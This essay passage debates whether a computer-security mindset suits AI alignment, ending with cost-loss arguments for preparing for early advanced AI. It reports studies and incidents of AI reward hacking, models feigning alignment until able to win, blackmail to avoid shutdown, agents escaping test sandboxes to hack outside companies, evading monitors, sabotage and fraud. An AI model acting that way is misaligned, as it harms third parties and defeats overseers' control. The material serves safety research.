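| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 15% | 26% | 11 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Plotting the chance of success against the number of doublings gives a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Coral would gladly help a project that started with a 15% chance, but gives up on this one.

Coral also thinks that Mr. Topaz cannot solve this by hiring an adviser, who would have to win an argument over every inconvenient precaution. In Coral's view, a project this novel needs a founder with the full security mindset, and should expect security to add at least two years or 50% to its development time, whichever is less. Because a rival can always copy a careful team's methods without the precautions, the careful team also needs a head start or far more money. Elspood's experience supports the emphasis on leaders. The best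 predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was how strongly its leaders supported security work, and one employer threatened to fire any developer who marked a defect as closed without fixing it. Most leaders have weaker reasons to care. Elspood recalls that after one of the largest data breaches in history, the retailer TJX paid millions of dollars in fines and its share price soon recovered.

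The curve is a model of how effort affects the chance of success, and Yudkowsky offers no measurements to show that security work multiplies the odds. Even if it does, early progress on a nearly hopeless project still has value. Ten doublings of the odds turn a chance of 1 in 1,000 into slightly better than even. The first five raise it only to 3%, but the last five would achieve little without them. Whether to give up on Mr. Topaz therefore depends on whether anyone is likely to do the remaining work.

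A reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy objected that banks accept a tolerable loss to fraud each year rather than buy the elaborate protection that security experts recommend. If the experts were right, the reader wrote, the financial system should be about to collapse. Coral concedes much of this in the dialogue. Fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for software that handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. The argument for building in security from the start is persuasive only if something is likely to find the flaws and nobody can repair the damage afterwards.

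### Search without an attacker

Coral argues for designing an AI system as if it will be attacked, even though it could fail with no attacker present. The reason is that attackers are dangerous because of "the optimization part". Optimisation means searching through many options for the one that does best by some measure.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant used random numbers in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) to show that selecting for an extreme can make a rare outcome almost certain, even when nobody has hostile intent. A number drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being greater than 4. Among a million such numbers, about 32 on average are greater than 4, so the largest almost certainly is.

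Garrabrant's other example concerns a goal that is slightly wrong. A system is given random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and it picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, its pick is nearly as likely to be close to 0 as close to 1. With a million, its pick will almost certainly be very close to 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 hardly matters with ten numbers, but with a million it moves the pick to the opposite end. A small error in a goal can therefore have little effect on a weak system but completely change what a strong one does.

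In these examples, the search favours plans with the flaw because the flaw raises their score. A flaw that doesn't affect the score is no more common among the best plans than among the rest. Safeguards and goals are at risk when getting round them improves the score, and *AI safety mindset* describes two cases in which it would. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an AI that maximises a reward signal, which Hutter imagined people sending when they approved of its actions. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. The researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for finding ways to compress its data would take up science and art. It would get more reward by having something encrypt an endless stream of zeros, which would then look like random noise, and reveal the key, so that a huge amount of data suddenly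 became easy to compress.

In both cases the designer thought of a good way to earn the reward and overlooked a better one. A bridge builder has to find only one design that stands up, but someone who claims that a goal will lead a powerful AI to behave well is claiming that every harmful option scores lower than good behaviour, including options nobody has thought of. This resembles a cryptographer's claim that every attack on a cipher will fail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some gap between what developers intend and what a system pursues is inevitable. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. The paper adds that developers can't tell in advance how much optimisation will make the gap harmful, and calls for a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems.

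AI systems can now find software flaws that people have missed for years. *Scaling Intelligence*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, says Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Mozilla found 271 in Firefox in a single evaluation with Mythos. But people had directed Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. Its success is good evidence that a determined search would find holes in an AI company's safeguards, but much weaker evidence that a system given some other task would start looking for them.

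*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, a short post from the same online debate, tries to fill this gap by arguing that the whole purpose of an advanced AI is to work out what is true, so a capable enough system will discover any false assumption on which its safety depends. For instance, a developer might delete dangerous material from the training data and assume that the system will never learn it, but a very capable system could infer what was missing from what remained. The developer would then wish that the system were less intelligent, which is the mark of an adversarial situation. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024) develops the same argument. It works well for safeguards that rely on keeping a system ignorant. It is less convincing for other safeguards, because a system that discovers a way around one may have no reason to use it.

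A reader of *AI safety mindset* found one modest claim defensible, namely that anyone who builds a system to maximise something should assume it will do so extremely well. The reader thought a more ambitious claim, about gradient descent, was much more speculative. Gradient descent is the standard way of training AI, and it adjusts the numbers inside a network step by step to reduce its errors. The claim is that using it to produce something impressive may also produce a system that pursues a goal of its own and works against its makers. The reply was that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans care about other things. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, among others, rejects this comparison.

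*AI safety mindset* distinguishes three levels of security: enough to stop your little brother from reading your files, enough to stop a major government from reading them, and enough to stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants. Humans can't achieve the third, so the first line of defence must be an AI that doesn't want to harm people or disable other precautions, rather than a hostile superintelligence that is locked up. One proposed check, the Omni Test, is to imagine that the system suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would then hurt people, the designers have built the wrong system, even if it is currently too weak to do any damage.

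The model for this is how NASA treats software for space probes. If a probe's computer would crash when seven planets lined up, NASA's engineers would fix it without asking whether the planets ever will, because the crash shows that the code does not work as they believed. The Omni Test is hard to carry out for AI, though, because nobody can make a system omnipotent to see what happens. Developers have to judge a system's goals from how it behaves while it is weak.

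### Only one real try

Engineers normally learn a lot from failures. Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) argues that learning from failure will not work for artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far more capable than people), because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

The essay begins with Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers could not repair it in person, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Viking 1 never received another message, so the engineers could not correct the mistake. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, in 1993 after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser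 vapours had leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes until they exploded. NASA understood the physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce 11 months of weightless flight on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the same comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Adler's review, they think controlling superintelligence would be like the most difficult space missions, but harder.

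A project can include thousands of harmless experiments and still allow only one attempt at the whole. Yudkowsky uses the fall of France in 1940 to answer the objection that AI companies will get many tries because they will build many weaker systems first. French soldiers could lose a skirmish without losing the country, and their generals had studied the previous war closely, but France had only one chance to find out whether the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, would protect it in the new war.

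People can survive only those AI experiments in which the system either can't defeat humanity or doesn't try to. Developers have to use these experiments to predict how a system will behave when it could defeat humanity, and such a system may be able to tell which situation it is in. If it had goals its makers would reject, and reasoned well, it would act as they wanted until it had a good chance of winning. Yudkowsky compares relying on such experiments to lending someone ten dollars to judge whether they can be trusted with a billion.

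Yudkowsky says that people won't learn enough from weaker systems, which leaves room for them to learn something. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks replied that this is a question of degree, and that *Irretrievability* does little to settle it. Marks agrees that there will be moments when a mistake could be irreversible, but expects work with weaker AI to reduce the danger substantially. That work includes studying the faults of weaker systems, strengthening the world's defences and using those systems to do safety research. How much it helps would depend on how long people have with the weaker systems and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones.

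Daniel Kokotajlo sided mostly with Yudkowsky but treated both "first" and "critical" in the phrase "first critical try" as matters of degree. A try is "first" to the extent that conditions differ from anything tested before. The first rocket to leave the atmosphere is an extreme case, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule with new astronauts hardly counts. A try is "critical" to the extent that failure is unacceptable. Kokotajlo expects several first critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If each carried an independent one-in-three chance of disaster, the chance of getting through two would be $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3}$, or about 44%. Kokotajlo put the chance of failure under the companies' current plans at 80% or 90%, mainly because the companies are racing each other. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was lower because governments might agree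 on rules.

These figures are judgements, but dividing the problem this way suggests what developers could do. They can make a first critical try less of a first by testing the system in conditions it can't distinguish from real use, and less critical by adding monitoring and backup defences that limit the damage. Kokotajlo also hopes that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, might reveal a dangerous goal in time to stop. Another commenter replied that the company would carry on even then, for fear that a competitor would catch up.

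A space mission can succeed on the first try. Viking 1 was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked for six years. Yudkowsky's explanation is that aerospace engineers attempt only what should work according to established science. He says they would refuse to design a contagious virus to make people immortal, because nobody understands ageing well enough to begin. He thinks people understand the inner workings of AI even less. His case therefore depends at least as much on this claim about present understanding as on there being only one try.

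### Reasons to assume the worst

In December 2021 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris realised that he had been confusing two arguments for worst-case assumptions. He wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) to separate them and ended up identifying six arguments. Commenting on a draft, Mary Phuong suggested dividing them into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to work on the cases in which they do.

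The strongest reason to design AI as if it faced an adversary is that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers would reject, would be optimising against the people overseeing it. If it proposes actions to a team of ten clever reviewers, it will probably find a harmful one that they miss, even if harmful actions are rare, because it is looking for them. In this case Shlegeris accepts Yudkowsky's standard and wants safeguards that people can strongly argue are infallible. The argument fails if there is no such AI, or if the harmful options are so hard to find that even a capable adversary would miss them.

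A different reason, which applies even without an adversary, is that most possible outcomes are bad, so a process with no preference among them will probably produce a bad one. Some researchers believe that most of the systems gradient descent could produce are misaligned. Shlegeris argues that gradient descent is not an adversary, so the risk depends on how common the misaligned systems are. If half of the possible systems were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

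He had missed this distinction, which affects what counts as progress. Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 100 systems, 20 of which are misaligned. A method that rules out ten of those 20 reduces the risk from 20% to 11%. But suppose training has already produced a misaligned system that can get around its safeguards in 20 ways. Blocking ten of them achieves very little, because the system can use any of the other ten. Ordinary statistics are therefore appropriate for judging the training process, but safeguards that may have to contain its result should be held to security standards. Garrabrant's argument complicates this a little, because training is itself a search for systems that score well. If misaligned systems tend to score higher than safe ones, training will produce them more often than a simple count suggests.

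The planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their projects to go better than they do, is another reason for pessimism that applies even without an adversary. It justifies correcting a forecast by about as much as similar forecasts have been wrong in the past, but not assuming the worst. One reviewer fairly criticized Shlegeris for adding it to the end of the list without explaining how it related to the rest.

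The other three are mainly reasons for choosing what to work on. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody is listening, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Shlegeris gives the example of researchers who develop a training method on the assumption that they will have no tools for looking inside the system. They expect to have some, but want a method that doesn't depend on them. The adversary can be imaginary. The approach fails when the assumption makes the problem impossible, or when the general solution takes so many more resources than a limited one that nobody uses it.

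"Murphyjitsu" means going through many unlikely failures and preventing each of them. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist who joins the staff labelling an AI system's training data and corrupts the data. He doesn't expect this to happen, but thinks there may be 100 other scenarios that are about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance, there would be a 39% chance of at least one happening, and preventing half of them would reduce that to 22%. Murphyjitsu is much like ordinary paranoia and works well against accidents, but it would hinder an adversary much less, because the adversary could choose any of the remaining 50 scenarios.

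The last reason is that effort makes the most difference when the outcome is in doubt. On a logistic curve, a small improvement in the odds raises the chance of success, $p$, by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%, so the same work achieves about 25 times as much at 50%. Researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely should therefore concentrate on situations worse than they expect, where success is less certain. This argument doesn't depend on an adversary, but it does depend on how likely those situations are. If one is 50 times less likely than the situation they expect, a 25-fold advantage isn't enough. By the same argument, anyone as pessimistic as Coral should work on situations that are better than they expect.

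## The case that machine learning is unlike computer security

Quintin Pope thinks the security mindset is a poor guide to training AI systems to have good values. Pope explained why in 2023, in a long reply to a podcast on which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of such a catastrophe at around 5%.

### Most fields are not like security

Pope takes the security mindset to include the prediction that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to which alignment research will be hard or worthwhile. Pope argues that most human activities are not much like security, and that if the mindset helped with a wide range of problems, many more people would have practised it, yet most find it strange. Pope's main example is raising children, because it is the only known way to give values to a general intelligence. Pope imagines a parenting manual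 on how to prove that your children will have exactly the goals you intend, and thinks it would give terrible advice.

A reader who lived with three small children replied that parents should look at childproofing, which means checking a house for ways a toddler could get hurt. The reader conceded that this has little to do with values, and suggested lesson planning as a closer comparison. A careful teacher chooses many examples so that pupils can't easily infer the wrong rule. Parents still manage without proofs, but one badly brought-up child can do far less damage than a superintelligence.

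The comparison with other fields gives only a starting expectation. It matters more whether AI development has an opponent, as security does.

### Tolerance of random changes

Pope also lists ways in which a trained network differs from a conventional program. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance. They can train copies of a model on separate tasks, then add together the changes to the numbers inside each copy to get one model that is good at several of the tasks. They can also join parts of different models without retraining them. Doubling the size of a model usually works without other adjustments, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice the size may explode. Password systems are also delicate, since adding the salt after hashing a password instead of before makes the salt almost useless. Pope compares machine learning to quantum mechanics,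 where analogies with bouncing balls or waves soon become misleading.

These examples are good evidence that networks tolerate changes that weren't designed to break them, but not that they can withstand an adversary. In Schneier's terms, this is the difference between Murphy's computer and Satan's. Readers pointed out in 2023 that researchers still couldn't secure a handwritten-digit recogniser against inputs designed to fool it, and that simple strategies could beat superhuman Go programs.

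Pope accepts that some users attack AI models successfully. But ChatGPT was not steering ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it misbehave. People aren't perfectly robust either. Starvation or extreme pain could make anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Pope argues that what matters is whether a system seeks or avoids situations that would corrupt it, and tested this on GPT-4 with an imaginary hospital scenario. In its answers, when GPT-4 accepted that it could control the cameras, it turned them off about half the time, and it almost always said it would alert staff or security. Avoiding corruption is a sensible standard, though a model's answer about an imaginary hospital is weak evidence of what it would do in a real one.

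Another reader thought the critics had mistaken the security mindset for a set of programming habits. Schneier's first example was about ants sent by mail rather than software, and one can look for ways to abuse a flexible system as well as a brittle one. This is a good answer to the argument about swapped layers, but it doesn't address Pope's strongest objection, that nobody is trying to make the system fail during training.

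### Whether the system thinks back

In computer security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Pope argues that a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a complete solution, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat it. The 99% figure applies to a single use of the method. If developers used it on 50 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one failure. Improving the method to 99.9% would reduce that chance to about 5%. The same improvement would help less against an adversary who could deliberately cause the remaining failures.

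Pope agrees that a bad enough failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI itself. But that AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't interfere with the training meant to prevent it. Pope thinks it is probably impossible to build safeguards that would hold against every hostile intelligence, and wants researchers to avoid creating one. Yudkowsky wants this too, but thinks it is much harder than Pope does.

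The reader with the small children replied that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system "thinks back", and thinking is the whole purpose of AI. Pope answered that the laws governing the training process do not think back, even if some of the minds it produces do. The reader accepted that, but training is still a search for whatever scores well on the data and goals people have chosen, and the reader expected most choices to produce misaligned systems. On this view, developers need the security mindset when they decide what to reward, before any system exists that could think back.

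By this point the two disagreed mainly about how hard it is to hit the target. Pope thinks that near-future training can produce only a narrow range of minds and that these will be more like humans than Yudkowsky expects, because successful learning methods resemble one another and most of the data is human writing. Pope cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40 quantities. The result suggests that trained networks vary less than their size implies, but it does not show how many would have good values.

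Pope rejects the comparison with evolution because evolution did not train people's tastes directly. It shaped the genes that set up the brain's learning process and its rewards. Yudkowsky's example is people's love of ice cream, a food that did not exist while humans were evolving. Pope replies that each person learns their tastes afresh, and people who eat ice cream like it because their brains reward them for eating it. Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions, but admits this is not easy because developers often don't know exactly what their reward functions favour. A critic replied that this advice amounts to asking for the correct reward function, which is the original problem.

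Pope also claims that training a system on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. On this view, a language model predicts text without having the goal of predicting it. Later evidence can test this claim.

### Proof of concept or get out

Another group of critics says that AI safety writers have adopted the suspicion of security researchers without their discipline. Hackers have a rule, "POC or GTFO", which means "proof of concept or get out". *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), by the pseudonymous forum writer lc, explains that people earn no credit for arguing that a product has a flaw, however good the argument, until somebody has demonstrated a failure, preferably in real use but at least in a toy program.

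The rule is meant to counter how easily people gain a reputation by predicting disaster. People don't notice when a large company avoids a ransomware attack, and within a few years they forget the warnings that were wrong. A writer who lists every possible failure can therefore look prescient when half of them happen. Alarm also increases demand for security researchers. Beginners invent attacks that nearly work, because they forget that the defenders have been thinking too. lc calls this "seeing ghosts", a chess term for when a player who can't analyse a position imagines attacks that aren't there and loses track of the real weaknesses.

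The post illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s between a partygoer and the programmer of fingerd, a small network service. The partygoer worries that mistakes in handling memory could let strangers run their own code. Neither understands the problem well, so they agree to defend against an attack that wouldn't work, and years later most of the internet goes down. In a second version, the programmer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one, finds that the original idea was wrong, and suggests a better defence. Even then, a cleverer attack eventually succeeds. lc says that both characters lack the security mindset, because the lasting solution is to change the programming language or its tools so that such mistakes can't happen. lc is therefore criticising untested warnings, but agrees with Yudkowsky about what a good defence looks like.

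Readers of lc's post pointed out that demonstrations have limits. Worked examples can prove that a system has a vulnerability, but not that it has none. Few people outside the AI companies had access to the most capable models, and nobody should want a working demonstration of a misaligned superintelligence. Small demonstrations can also exaggerate a danger. One critic recalled a predicted failure in which a self-reinforcing pattern takes over training. It appeared in a toy experiment and disappeared in a more realistic one, but far fewer people heard about the second result.

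The best reply is that the burden of proof depends on the claim. If Alice tells Bob that his software has a particular flaw, he can reasonably ask her to prove it. But if Bob says he is 99.99999% sure that his software has no serious flaws, Alice can doubt him without being able to point to one. Any example she gives is only an illustration, and refuting it would not justify his confidence.

A critic objected that Alice's doubt rests on decades of software whose makers wrongly thought it secure, and that AI has no such history. Mozilla's developers, for instance, treat some unexploited crashes as security flaws because hackers have exploited so many similar ones. Another participant pointed to cryptographers, who held a conference on post-quantum cryptography in 2006, when the best demonstration of the threat was a quantum computer that had factored 15. They could prepare that early because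 Shor had shown mathematically what a larger machine would do, and nobody has a comparable theorem about misaligned AI.

Alice's position is sound, but it supports only doubt. Someone who says that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone is also making a confident claim and needs evidence for it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of such evidence. A later reviewer of lc's post suggested a gentler rule for both sides, that each should either produce a proof of concept or admit to being unsure.

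### Alignment training that carries over

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. They first trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

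Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (short pieces of text) lowered it to about 1%. The researchers then matched that result with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised a person who faced a dilemma, rather than facing one itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

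This is good evidence for Pope's view that training can instil values without blocking each bad action separately. It also supports Pope's expectation that new abilities will create ordinary engineering problems for alignment rather than make existing methods useless. Kutasov and colleagues traced much of the misbehaviour to safety training that was mostly chat, although the models had since learned to use software tools. Just adding tool descriptions to the training tasks helped.

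However, nobody was searching for the remaining failures, so the 1% does not show how the model would fare if somebody did. The study also shows that a model can do well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic had trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. Like elspood's client with the website filters, the developers had fixed the examples they knew about.

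Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then learn different values, depending on the documents. Pope expects data to have this kind of influence, but the result also means that a developer can't tell which values a model has learned just by checking that its alignment training showed good behaviour.

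### Agents that broke into other companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI (2026) described as "a rather narrow testing goal". Days later, Chan (2026) reported that Anthropic had said its own models hacked three organizations during testing. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Both companies had reduced the models' usual safeguards for these tests.

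Anthropic initially said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about causing harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. In a simulated version of the most serious case, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

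The incidents count against Pope's claim that adversarial pressure comes from users and not from the model. People had asked the agents to hack something, but not to attack these companies. An agent that looks for holes in its test environment and exploits them is an adversary in the broad sense, even if it is not hostile to its makers. Agents have also behaved badly outside hacking tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

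Pope's narrower claim still holds, because Pope always accepted that security thinking would apply once a misaligned system existed. Such systems now exist, at least under test conditions, so the barriers and monitors around them have to withstand a determined search for weaknesses. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

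OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. It also names cheating as a primary cause of the incident and says that training had reinforced similar behaviour.

### What training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a task is badly designed, cheating may earn the highest score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that added many disclaimers to win a reward intended for honesty. The company discarded three days of the model's training. In a review that spring, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments (sets of tasks with their graders) for problems such as cheating and broken tasks.

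Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such flaws in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by training a large model on 80 real environments that they knew allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat. In later simulations, it attacked outside companies' systems, tampered with its own scoring and tried to evade monitoring. The original model never made such attacks. When there was no clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned, and they found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

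The experiment is some evidence against Pope's claim that training almost never gives a system the goal of maximising its objective, because the model's written reasoning showed a strong goal of satisfying the grader. But it fits Pope's explanation of ice cream very well, because the developers rewarded bad actions and got more of them, in both old and new situations. Pope's advice not to reward bad actions was right, but two of the leading AI companies had been unable to follow it fully.

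The result also makes Pope's distinction between training and facing an adversary less clear. If 1% of a model's attempts happen upon a way to cheat that always earns full marks, reinforcement learning will make cheating more common, even though gradient descent isn't trying to defeat the grader. People who design training tasks therefore need to look for flaws as a security tester would, before any misaligned system exists, much as the reader with the small children had argued. Pope's argument is stronger for training in which a model learns from chosen examples, such as the advice conversations, because there is no grader to exploit.

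Some remedies are as odd as Pope said machine learning would be. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat. Standard correction made it appear aligned in chat but not in programming. To make the model less likely to connect cheating with other bad behaviour, the researchers then tried telling it during training that cheating was allowed, which few security engineers would have thought to do.

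The model Qi and colleagues trained was also very hard to identify as misaligned from ordinary behavioural tests. This makes Pope's 99% standard hard to apply in practice, because developers who can't reliably recognise failures can't tell whether a method works 99% of the time or 90%.

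## The case for preparing for fast progress that is not the most likely outcome

A government can decide how to prepare for the possibility that advanced AI arrives early without first settling whether training AI resembles computer security. It still needs a forecast, and Toby Ord argues that an honest one must cover a very wide range of years.

### Why the range should be wide

Ord's essay for Forethought begins with how widely informed people disagree. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Both camps are taking account of the evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for human-level AI fell from about 50 years away to about five over a five-year period,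 and many people known for long timelines now talk of 10 or 20 years, but the disagreement remains. Anyone who settles on a narrow range must believe that almost everyone outside it is mistaken, including people who know just as much. Ord notes that when two equally well-placed people disagree, the other person sees more clearly half the time.

Each expert's forecast also spans a wide range of dates. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped considerably. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach for a planner.

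Averaging in other people's higher estimates makes it hard to keep one's own estimate of the chance of fast progress very low. Suppose a minister puts the chance at 2%, an adviser puts it at 40%, and the minister thinks the adviser has a one-in-five chance of being right. The minister should then act on $0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 40\%$, or 9.6%. Someone who has studied the evidence closely may reasonably give other people's estimates less weight than this, but giving them none requires a lot of confidence.

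Forecasters with wide ranges can still differ greatly on the chance of early arrival. Kokotajlo's spring figures implied a 63% chance by January 2033. Ord puts about a 1 in 5 chance on transformative AI, a somewhat different milestone, within five years. He used that figure to consider whether another book, which would need about five years to have any effect, would come too late. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, his median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out nine months. In November, Erdil, who expects a long wait, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. So 20% is a reasonable figure to try out, though the three men are forecasting slightly different things.

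### The mayor and the volcano

Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be wrong to carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts also find that credible. Ord expects many ministers to make this mistake about AI when they hear that the experts can't agree, and to choose whichever date suits them.

Another mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events happen, when there will be time only for knee-jerk responses. He therefore wants governments to hedge by putting somewhat more effort into planning for early dates than their probability alone would suggest, because the world is least prepared for them.

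Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, calculate how likely an eruption of Vesuvius must be to justify evacuating the people who live nearby. They estimate that moving people away for three months would cost about €8,000 per resident. They assume that, if the volcano erupted, 10% of the residents would owe their lives to the evacuation. They value a life at €800,000, a minimum they infer from what the authorities offered families to leave the danger zone for good. Failing to evacuate before an eruption would therefore cost an average of €80,000 per resident, ten times as much as evacuating. On these figures, the authorities should evacuate once the chance of an eruption exceeds 10%.

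A scientist would normally call a 10% probability weak evidence. Marzocchi and Woo observe that some volcanologists hold back because they don't want to cause a false alarm, and argue that this caution protects the scientists more than the residents.

But Ord's mayor should not necessarily evacuate the town. If the eruption is equally likely at any time of year, a 20% chance over a year is only about 5% over any three months, which is half the evacuation threshold for Vesuvius. Marzocchi and Woo also recommend cheaper steps while the probability is still low, such as putting the emergency services on alert and commandeering extra buses. Each precaution has its own threshold, so a 20% annual chance can be high enough to justify planning an evacuation even if it is too low to justify ordering one.

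### When preparation is worth its cost

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model. In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) explain it with an outdoor event. Cancelling costs $C$. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and $L$ in bad weather, which has probability $p$. The average cost of going ahead is therefore $pL$, so the organiser should cancel if $p$ is greater than $C/L$.

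An organiser who cancels avoids the whole loss, but preparing for fast AI progress would prevent only part of it. The rule therefore needs another quantity. Let $p$ be the chance of fast progress, $L$ the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared, $r$ the share of that loss that preparation removes, and $c$ the cost of preparing. Without preparation, the expected loss (the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is $pL$. With preparation it is $p(1-r)L + c$. The second is smaller if

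$$p\,r\,L > c.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.2, $L$ is 100, $r$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 2. These figures are invented, and $L$ and $c$ can be in any unit as long as it is the same for both.

| | Loss if progress is slower (80%) | Loss if progress is fast (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Preparation | 2 | 72 | 16 |

Preparation reduces the expected loss by 6 and costs 2. A planner who considers only the 80% case sees no benefit from preparing, so does nothing and accepts an expected loss of 20 instead of 16, which includes the cost of preparing. Four times out of five, this decision will save 2 and look sensible.

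Preparation breaks even when $p$ equals $c/(rL)$, which is 6.7% here. Ord's and Kokotajlo's estimates are both well above that, so they can agree to prepare without settling their differences. Even the minister who started at 2% should prepare after listening to the adviser.

If a measure would also be useful under slower progress, the planner can subtract that benefit from $c$. This is why people draw up lists of low-regret policies for AI. When $c$ falls to zero, any chance of fast progress is enough to justify the measure, if it would help at all in that case.

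The rule applies separately to each addition to a plan. If a second package of measures also cost 2 but removed only another 5% of the original loss, it would prevent an average loss of 1, so it would not be worth buying. According to ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found a similar result in computer security, where a firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss from a breach, and usually much less. A later study questioned whether any fixed percentage holds.

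ENISA, the EU's network security agency, teaches the same calculation using the example of a company that suffers five virus attacks a year, each costing €15,000. Antivirus software that blocks 80% of them saves €60,000 and costs €25,000. A company can check those figures against its own records after a year or two, but nobody can do that for an event that has never happened.

ENISA reprints a warning from Bruce Schneier about estimating expected losses from rare disasters. In his example, the owner of a chlorine plant wants to know how much to spend on preventing a terrorist attack. A deadly explosion might cost the company $100 million or $10 billion, and its annual probability might be one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. Multiplying the lowest guesses justifies spending $10 a year, and multiplying the highest justifies $100,000.

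The problem is worse for AI because $L$ may include everyone's death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), uses the value that US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Jones told Gilson (2026), in a Stanford business school article, that people don't have to believe the probability is 90% before they act. That follows from the rule, but the rule also justifies a good deal of spending against dangers far less likely than 1%, if the imagined loss is large enough.

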